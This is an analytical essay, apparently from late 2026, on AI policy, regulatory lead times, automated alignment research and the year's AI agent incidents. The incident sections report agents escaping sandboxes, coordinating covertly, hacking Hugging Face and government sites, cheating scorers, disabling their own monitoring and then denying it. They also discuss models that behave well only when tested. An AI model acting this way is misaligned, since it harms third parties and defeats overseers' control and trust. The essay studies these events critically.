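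Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few votes in the election outside some local contests, but that strong legislation now had a much better chance because pro-safety campaign groups had done well and the industry's had done poorly. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Some of the drafting began well before the election. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat, opens with a title on governing frontier AI and a section on the federal testing centre.

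Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far more drastic bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the list of traits would catch existing systems. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The Sanders-Casar bill reflects more concern about loss of control than anything else before Congress, but it is also among those the president is least likely to sign.

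On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

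Then, in early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI joined the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026) describes ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, drafted by a foundation that works on relations between Britain and the United States. A company that signed the White House accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries principles made three sets of promises in about ten weeks, with no fines for breaking any of them.

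### Taking misalignment seriously

Several developments suggest that governments are taking misalignment more seriously. Before August 2025, no law in Europe or the United States required developers of general-purpose models to assess whether their models might escape human control. The EU and California now require this, and New York will from January. Britain funds research on AI systems that might work against their users, and even the US administration, which is committed to winning the AI race, has persuaded six companies to promise to monitor alignment. On paper, misalignment also gets a fair share of the attention. Loss of control is one of four risks in the European code, and evading control is one of three routes to catastrophe in California's definition.

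A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it demands much of anyone. The best-known research fund is about as large as an average year's grants from one philanthropist's foundation. A developer that breaks its own safety framework in California risks a fine that it could pay with an hour's revenue. The largest government programme on AI, the American one, is mainly about growth, hacking and China. In every jurisdiction with a duty to assess loss of control, the company does the first assessment.

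The sceptic seems closer to the truth about money and penalties in December 2026, while the optimist may be right about the direction. The European fines are large enough to matter if the Commission uses them against a company that neglects loss of control. Much also depends on whether the new Congress writes binding rules, and on whether those rules cover more than chatbots and data centres. (Laws can also arrive too late, however good they are.)

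Government attention has hardly reduced the value of an extra alignment researcher so far, because governments have funded so few others. It has probably made some kinds of work more valuable. Laws in Europe and California now require developers to assess whether a model could evade control, but even an assessment made in good faith could be wrong if the model detected that it was being tested. Better tests would make these laws more effective, as would officials who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

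The safety community already supplies some of those people. One *Trust but Verify* co-author has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and two others now work at Coefficient Giving. This makes it hard to say how much governments would have done without that community. If fewer people had worried about misalignment ten years ago, the office might have received fewer reports and had nobody trained to read them.

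## Can research and regulation arrive in time?

A slow takeoff gives companies and governments time to react, but how much time they need depends on the problem. Someone has to notice it, enough people have to agree that it is serious, researchers have to find a method that works, and developers have to put the method into use. Leaving a problem to others until it appears is safe only if

time to detect + time to agree + time to find a method + time to adopt it < time until the problem becomes catastrophic

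where both sides start from the first sign of the problem. Finding and adopting a method together make up the lead time, which runs from the start of research to a method in use. The stages can overlap, since a worried company may start research before anyone else agrees with it, so adding them up gives a somewhat pessimistic total.

The table below applies this condition to two problems in a five-year takeoff. All numbers are illustrative. One problem is agents that delete files without permission, and the other is models that behave well only when they recognise a test. Each becomes catastrophic at the end of the fifth year, when AI systems run most of the economy.

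| | Agents that delete files | Models that behave well only in tests |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Month 6 | Month 24 |
| Time to detect | 1 month | 12 months |
| Time to agree | 2 months | 12 months |
| Time to find a method | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time to adopt it | 3 months | 6 months |
| Fix in use | Month 18 | Month 78 |
| Problem becomes catastrophic | Month 60 | Month 60 |

Three and a half years before the deadline, companies have already stopped their agents from deleting files. They would have met the deadline even if they had waited two years for a law. Five years is too short for the fix for models that behave well only in tests, which comes a year and a half too late. If AI progress took twice as long, the first sign of this problem would come in month 48 and the catastrophe in month 120. The same 54 months of work would then finish in month 102, a year and a half before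 the catastrophe.

Early research could also get a fix in place by the deadline without slowing AI down. If researchers had worked on the problem from the start and had a method ready by month 24, the fix would be in use by month 54. But researchers who start before the first sign of the problem may misjudge what it will look like. In this example, they have to do more than three quarters of the work in advance, or the rest will take over six months and the fix will miss the deadline.

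### When to start the research

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord suggested that specific research on a distant risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it is hard to see far ahead. The researcher might pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it, or later tools might make the work much easier. Mainstream AI researchers might also do the work anyway, which is the main worry about safety research in a slow takeoff.

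Ord thought other kinds of work were more valuable early. A community preparing for the wrong problem wastes less effort if it changes direction sooner. A researcher who learns a skill at the start of a career can use it for longer. Growing the community can matter even more, since an hour spent persuading people to join might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore advised people to spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks for later decades.

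Ord also considered serial depth, meaning the number of steps that must be done in order. Even with more workers, builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. If safety research is similar, some of it has to start early. He was less certain of this effect than of any other, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he wanted people to spend on preparation is now over, and researchers can study systems that already do some of the things they were worried about. By his reasoning, direct research therefore deserves much more effort in 2026 than it did in 2014. He also made an exception for early research that helps a field win academic respect or find out whether a risk is real, and some early alignment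 work probably did both.

A commenter on Shlegeris's 2022 essay made a stronger case for starting safety research early, even for someone certain of a slow takeoff. If the takeoff lasts N years and the research takes N + 1, the research comes too late no matter how large N is. Nobody knows how long the research will take, and the commenter thought it needed calendar time as well as hours of work. Some results are also much more useful early. If someone proved that no AI built with today's methods can be safe, the world would have far more options if it learned this now rather than in ten years, when companies and governments might depend on such systems.

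The same commenter pointed out that after someone finds a method, everyone with a supercomputer still has to understand and apply it. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win general acceptance. People had to gather evidence, refine the arguments and write good textbooks, and some opponents never changed their minds.

This comparison may overstate how long adoption would take. Geologists had no financial reason to accept plate tectonics, but AI companies can adopt a safety method quickly if it also improves their products, as they did with RLHF. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so researchers would not need to convince a whole profession at first. But if a method makes models slower or less capable, each company has a reason to doubt that it is necessary, and even a few companies could take years to agree.

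Hanson would expect early researchers to do much less than three quarters of the work, because he thinks people need a concrete design to anticipate problems well. He also told AI Impacts that it made sense to start building a research field only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time left before people need it. In 2019, when he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, this was an argument against recruiting safety researchers.

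In 2026 the same rule seems to support recruiting them. At its past growth rate of 21% a year, the technical safety field doubles about every 3.6 years, so a five-year takeoff would leave it only about 2.6 times its starting size. Anyone who thinks such a takeoff has begun, and wants a much larger field before it ends, needs to start expanding the field soon.

Hanson's point about concrete systems is still a good one, since nobody could have measured how often chatbots flatter their users before chatbots existed. But concrete systems only help researchers study the faults those systems have. In the example, month 24 is the earliest anyone can study a model that behaves well only in tests, and even then researchers may take a year to realise they have one.

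### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large law can take to pass and apply. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The first prohibitions applied in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, but providers of those models could not be fined until August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the last rules will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

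Late technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, caused part of the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. By then, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was relying on the code of practice instead.

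Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. The rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU Council gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), weeks before the first of these rules would have applied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act requires too much of companies and that the amendments hardly change this.

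The duties on general-purpose models moved faster than the rest. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. Lawmakers added one during negotiations, and its duties applied less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Starting a new law at that point would probably have taken longer. An unfinished bill on roughly the right subject can therefore save years, even if its drafters didn't foresee the problem.

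Smaller legislatures can be quicker. California's first bill on the most advanced models appeared in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, less than two years after the first bill. SB 53 was also easier to pass because it is much lighter than the European law.

In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs to being able to do all of them. If a parliament proposed a law at the start of that period and worked at the AI Act's pace, it would publish the final text a few months after AI could do every job. A law on California's schedule would arrive a year before that point.

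Both schedules start when someone proposes a law, but reacting in time depends on the whole delay from the first sign of a problem. Two older technologies give a better idea of that delay.

| | First clear warning | Early limits | Broad agreement or ban | End of most use worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1978, United States, most aerosols | 1987, international treaty | 2010 |
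| Leaded petrol | 1924 | 1970s, United States | 1996, American ban for road vehicles | 2021 |

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses four years later. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. Later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out, which developing countries had to complete by 2010.

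Regulating leaded petrol took far longer. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, soon after the lead additive went on sale. Its makers suspended sales, but in 1926 an official committee found no good grounds for a ban. The lead industry then paid for most of the research on the additive's safety for decades. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 97 years after the refinery deaths.

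The ozone case went faster mainly because the alternatives were cheap. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in spray cans almost at once, and the large chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes needed for other uses. Governments also had few producers to regulate. Molina and Rowland had described a specific chemical mechanism that other scientists could check, and satellites and ground stations could measure the damage independently of the industry. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and let its members tighten the limits as the evidence improved.

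Leaded petrol had few of these advantages. It harmed people gradually, with no single event that a victim could trace to it, and the companies that sold it controlled much of the evidence. American carmakers came to need unleaded fuel partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to reduce smog, so efforts to fix a more visible problem helped to remove lead from petrol.

AI resembles the ozone case because it has few leading producers. But a company can't simply replace its most capable model with a safer one that is equally useful, as a hairspray maker could replace a propellant. AI companies also control most of the evidence about their models, much as the lead industry did, and no instrument can detect hidden misalignment the way satellites can measure ozone loss. Even in the ozone case, which was fast, 13 years passed between the warning and the treaty. That delay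 was tolerable because the ozone layer deteriorated slowly and can recover over several decades once people stop damaging it, but an AI takeover might be irreversible.

### Can AI shorten the research?

AI could help safety research arrive in time by doing the research itself. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build superintelligence safely might take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, while human researchers are slow and scarce. AI that people could trust and that matched the best human experts at alignment research could do the work at least as well as people alone, and much faster.

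This has started to happen for some problems. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents worked on one problem for a total of about 800 hours. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means a method works as well as training a model on correct answers. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows more clearly how quickly agents reduced ten measurable faults. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent used the score to choose what to try next. For most faults, the agents tested more than 150 methods this way.

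The best methods closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. On the seven faults for which the 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The comparison with the researchers somewhat favours the agents, partly because the best of 150 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is.

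Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The audit covered only those ten faults, so the result doesn't show that an AI can replace a company's alignment training in three days. But it suggests that once developers can measure a fault, finding a method to reduce it may take days instead of years.

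The agents depended on existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fault may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so a single test would take as long as a hundred of the study's experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

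Judging which research is worth doing is much harder to score. Anthropic calls it an important skill because a poor choice of direction can waste a lot of time. *TASTE*, a test published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than guessing. Other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time.

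The models that did no better than guessing came out between late 2025 and summer 2026, so general progress in AI over those months doesn't seem to have produced this skill on its own.

Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues got the higher human score by having pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements, then keeping only the comparisons where one of them was confident and had seen a large difference in quality. One reader of the LessWrong summary of *TASTE* thought that both the researchers and the models had too few resources to judge the proposals carefully. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. A longer test might give different results, since Fable 5 improved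 from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and how to score it. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher on average than the best human expert on each task, and could reach the same score with less than half the computing power. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

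This suggests dividing the work between people and AI. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes leaving "number-go-up" tasks, where anyone can check a numerical result, to AI, while people decide which numbers are worth improving. People would also keep the questions that are hard to express as a number, such as whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models. That question is close to the centre of the dispute over slow takeoff, because the case for leaving safety to others assumes that fixes for today's models will also work on smarter ones.

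People may also have trouble checking what the agents have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated, and sometimes raised it without achieving the task's purpose. In the study of ten faults, a monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of attempts, and none of those attempts produced the method chosen for any fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that, without a trustworthy benchmark, such errors could go unnoticed and lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

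In the five-year example, AI therefore helps most with file deletion, which companies would have solved in time anyway. Deleted files are easy to count, so AI agents might cut six months of research to a week. Models that behave well only in tests are much harder to fix, because agents get a misleading score whenever the model recognises the test. If people first built a test that the model couldn't recognise, and agents then did the two years of research in two months, the fix would be in use by month 56 instead of month 78. That is early enough, but detection and agreement would still take two years, because AI agents can't make a board or a parliament agree faster.

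The deadline may also move closer. The tasks in Sherburn's test represent research at leading AI companies, and most of that research makes models more capable. Suppose AI also doubled the speed of this progress after month 24, bringing the catastrophe forward to month 42. Detection and agreement would last until month 48, so the fix would come too late even if the research took no time.

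## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 lead companies and governments to do?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly got into computer systems they had no permission to enter. The incidents did fairly little damage, so they are close to the early warnings that the case for leaving safety to others relies on. Both companies responded within weeks, mostly by containing their models more tightly. They have made less progress on understanding why the models behaved this way.

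### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. Some agents found ways to leave each other messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face.

Three investigators from the evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's shorter account under the same title (2026). The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

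OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They had read online that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

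A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, mostly from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026).

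On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government ones. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

Anthropic searched its test transcripts and found four earlier incidents, which had a simpler cause. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of a sandbox.

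### How long the responses took

The table lists the main responses and how long each took. Times for the Hugging Face break-in are measured from 11 July, when agents first ran their own commands on the platform's computers.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Time since the incident | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and begins stopping the tests | 8 days | Containment |
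| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in | 10 days | Disclosure |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, and wider monitoring | 38 days | Mainly containment |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 46 days | Disclosure and causes |
| September | The Australian government learns of the Medicare breach | About 3 months | Disclosure |
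| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models after another escape | Same day | Containment |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports that it has suspended live internet access in its internal tests | About 3 months after the false police tip | Containment and disclosure |
| 23 October | OpenAI describes its new training environment without internet access | 33 days after the September escape | Containment |
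| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in | 128 days | Inadequate safeguards |
| November | Australia plans tougher rules for AI | About 5 months after the Medicare breach | Regulation |

OpenAI was slower to respond than counting from the break-in suggests. An agent left the first message on the message board on 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service they were using to communicate. Security staff repaired it, incidentally erasing the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board.

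OpenAI therefore began a full investigation about eight weeks after the team's first observation. By then, Hugging Face had already announced a break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI had not known its agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had programs that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later estimated that the current version of these programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Some employees noticed the failure, as the case for leaving safety to others assumes they would, but the information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

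People outside the companies often waited longer to learn of incidents. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

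### Containing the models

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first round of changes. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay.

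The wider monitoring was expensive too, adding roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A simple detector checks the model's internal activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful programs, which examine what the model has done. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

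The break-in was only part of the reason for these changes. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. OpenAI may therefore have made some of the changes even without the break-in.

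About a month after OpenAI announced the August changes, another model escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the pause about five days after the escape, and hours after disclosing that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

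Training resumed without live internet access. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these routes, but less reassuring that some remained after the August work. By 18 November, the company could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

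Anthropic made similar changes. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In its hacking tests, a new program now blocks a model's attempt to escape before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

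### Finding the causes

Containment can stop a model from doing damage, but Anthropic acknowledges that such measures "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". Both companies have investigated why, and both think cheating during training was one reason.

OpenAI's agents were also very persistent. Before the break-in, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI found that some agents took greater risks as they spent more effort on a task. Agents also adopted goals from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's computers, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

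OpenAI has changed its training to reward agents that ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. It is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. These changes are aimed at the causes of the incidents, but they may conflict with what customers want, because an agent that keeps trying is often more useful than one that gives up.

OpenAI faced this conflict in September, when it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is one of the better examples of a company correcting itself, since OpenAI held back the release because of the model's behaviour and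 not just a weak sandbox.

To test its explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and was willing to tamper with its own reward. None of the other models Anthropic tested, including the same model before this training, misbehaved as badly. This is fairly strong evidence that cheating in training can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think it is the only cause.

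Anthropic had started working on this problem before the summer. In February, it threw away three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, because it thought its risks were growing faster than its defences. A company can evidently respond to warning signs that the public never sees. But this work didn't prevent the incidents, partly because Anthropic had largely overlooked tests run by outside partners.

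In October, OpenAI reported that agents on two coding tasks had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken a system that monitors misbehaviour. One of them then denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation and planned stricter safety requirements.

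These two cases seem to have done little harm, but they are worrying because much of the response to the July break-in was more monitoring. Monitoring is a good substitute for understanding a model only as long as the model doesn't interfere with the monitoring.

OpenAI also wants to require better evidence, in the form of safety cases, before it continues training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. By November, the company had begun using safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. A safety case could force OpenAI to deal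 with unexplained behaviour before it builds a stronger model, but the company has a large financial interest in finding its own argument convincing.

### Outside investigators

An outside investigator has less reason than an internal one to be easily convinced. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood team about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and METR took no payment. Greenblatt called this an excellent precedent.

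But the agreement limited the team to what the agents did and why. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another one. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the team could not examine the warnings in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own computers. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested requiring it by law for serious incidents.

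METR has also asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). OpenAI later gave outside researchers broader access. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, a subject the August agreement had excluded.

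### Customers, investors and governments

There is little sign that customers punished OpenAI. In September, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing subscribers' heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Customers had little direct reason to leave, since the Hugging Face incident had not affected their data or interrupted OpenAI's products. Some may have left anyway, but demand was still strong.

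Investors also seem to have been worried about things other than the incidents. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn, and the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to concern about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. The incidents may have added to the political pressure on the industry, but the coverage gives little reason to think investors were demanding safer agents.

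Employees and competitors probably had more influence. Beaumont reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers raised. Anthropic began searching for its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A visible failure at one company helped uncover hidden failures at another, as an optimist about gradual AI progress would hope.

California's lawsuit could eventually add a financial penalty. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has written that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner, and the state's lawyers may well quote this. If a court makes OpenAI pay, other companies will have a stronger reason to be careful, but they may also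 have a reason to publish less about what went wrong.

By early December, Congress had still not passed a binding federal law on misaligned agents. OpenAI has asked for one in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), which cites the company's own incidents as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards and says governments should require developers to secure the systems they control.

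### Did the early failures lead to correction?

Optimists can point to how much the companies did without a court order. Within about three months of the break-in, OpenAI had paused training twice, delayed a release and accepted an outside investigation, and both companies had spent heavily on security. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

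A sceptic would reply that the pauses were short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. OpenAI had begun releasing stronger models well before that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking, and the model was on sale by 11 September, two months after the break-in. In November, many staff at both companies still doubted that their strongest models could be released safely.

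The optimist seems right that visible failures make companies act, even without much pressure from customers. But the September escape is good evidence for the sceptic, because a new model got around defences that OpenAI had just strengthened. A company that keeps building more capable models will have to keep strengthening its defences, and it may not always get a harmless warning first.

The incidents have also changed where an extra safety researcher is most useful. Companies now have strong reasons to build better sandboxes, and far more engineers to do it than any nonprofit could hire. But independent research into why agents misbehave is still very scarce. Such research into the best-known incident of the year began with three people working at OpenAI's offices for six days.

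## Could markets cause the harm instead of correcting it?

Some researchers worry more about AI that does what its buyers want than about AI that does something its developer wanted to prevent, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Market pressure could cause harm by leading companies and governments to keep replacing people with AI that does the work better and more cheaply. People could then lose their influence over the economy and the state, even if no AI ever disobeyed an order.

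Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this argument in the most detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so even selfish rulers have a reason to educate their citizens and avoid enraging them. A dictator's guards can refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas have also depended on people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

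AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other work. AI may eventually do almost any mental task, including those people would otherwise move to. Without intending any harm, a company would then replace its staff to cut costs, and a government would automate its army because a rival had done so. A lonely person might likewise prefer an endlessly patient chatbot to a friend who is often busy.

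If this went too far, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour. AI companies could also spend their profits lobbying for laws that let them automate more. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect a loss of influence in one system to spread to the others.

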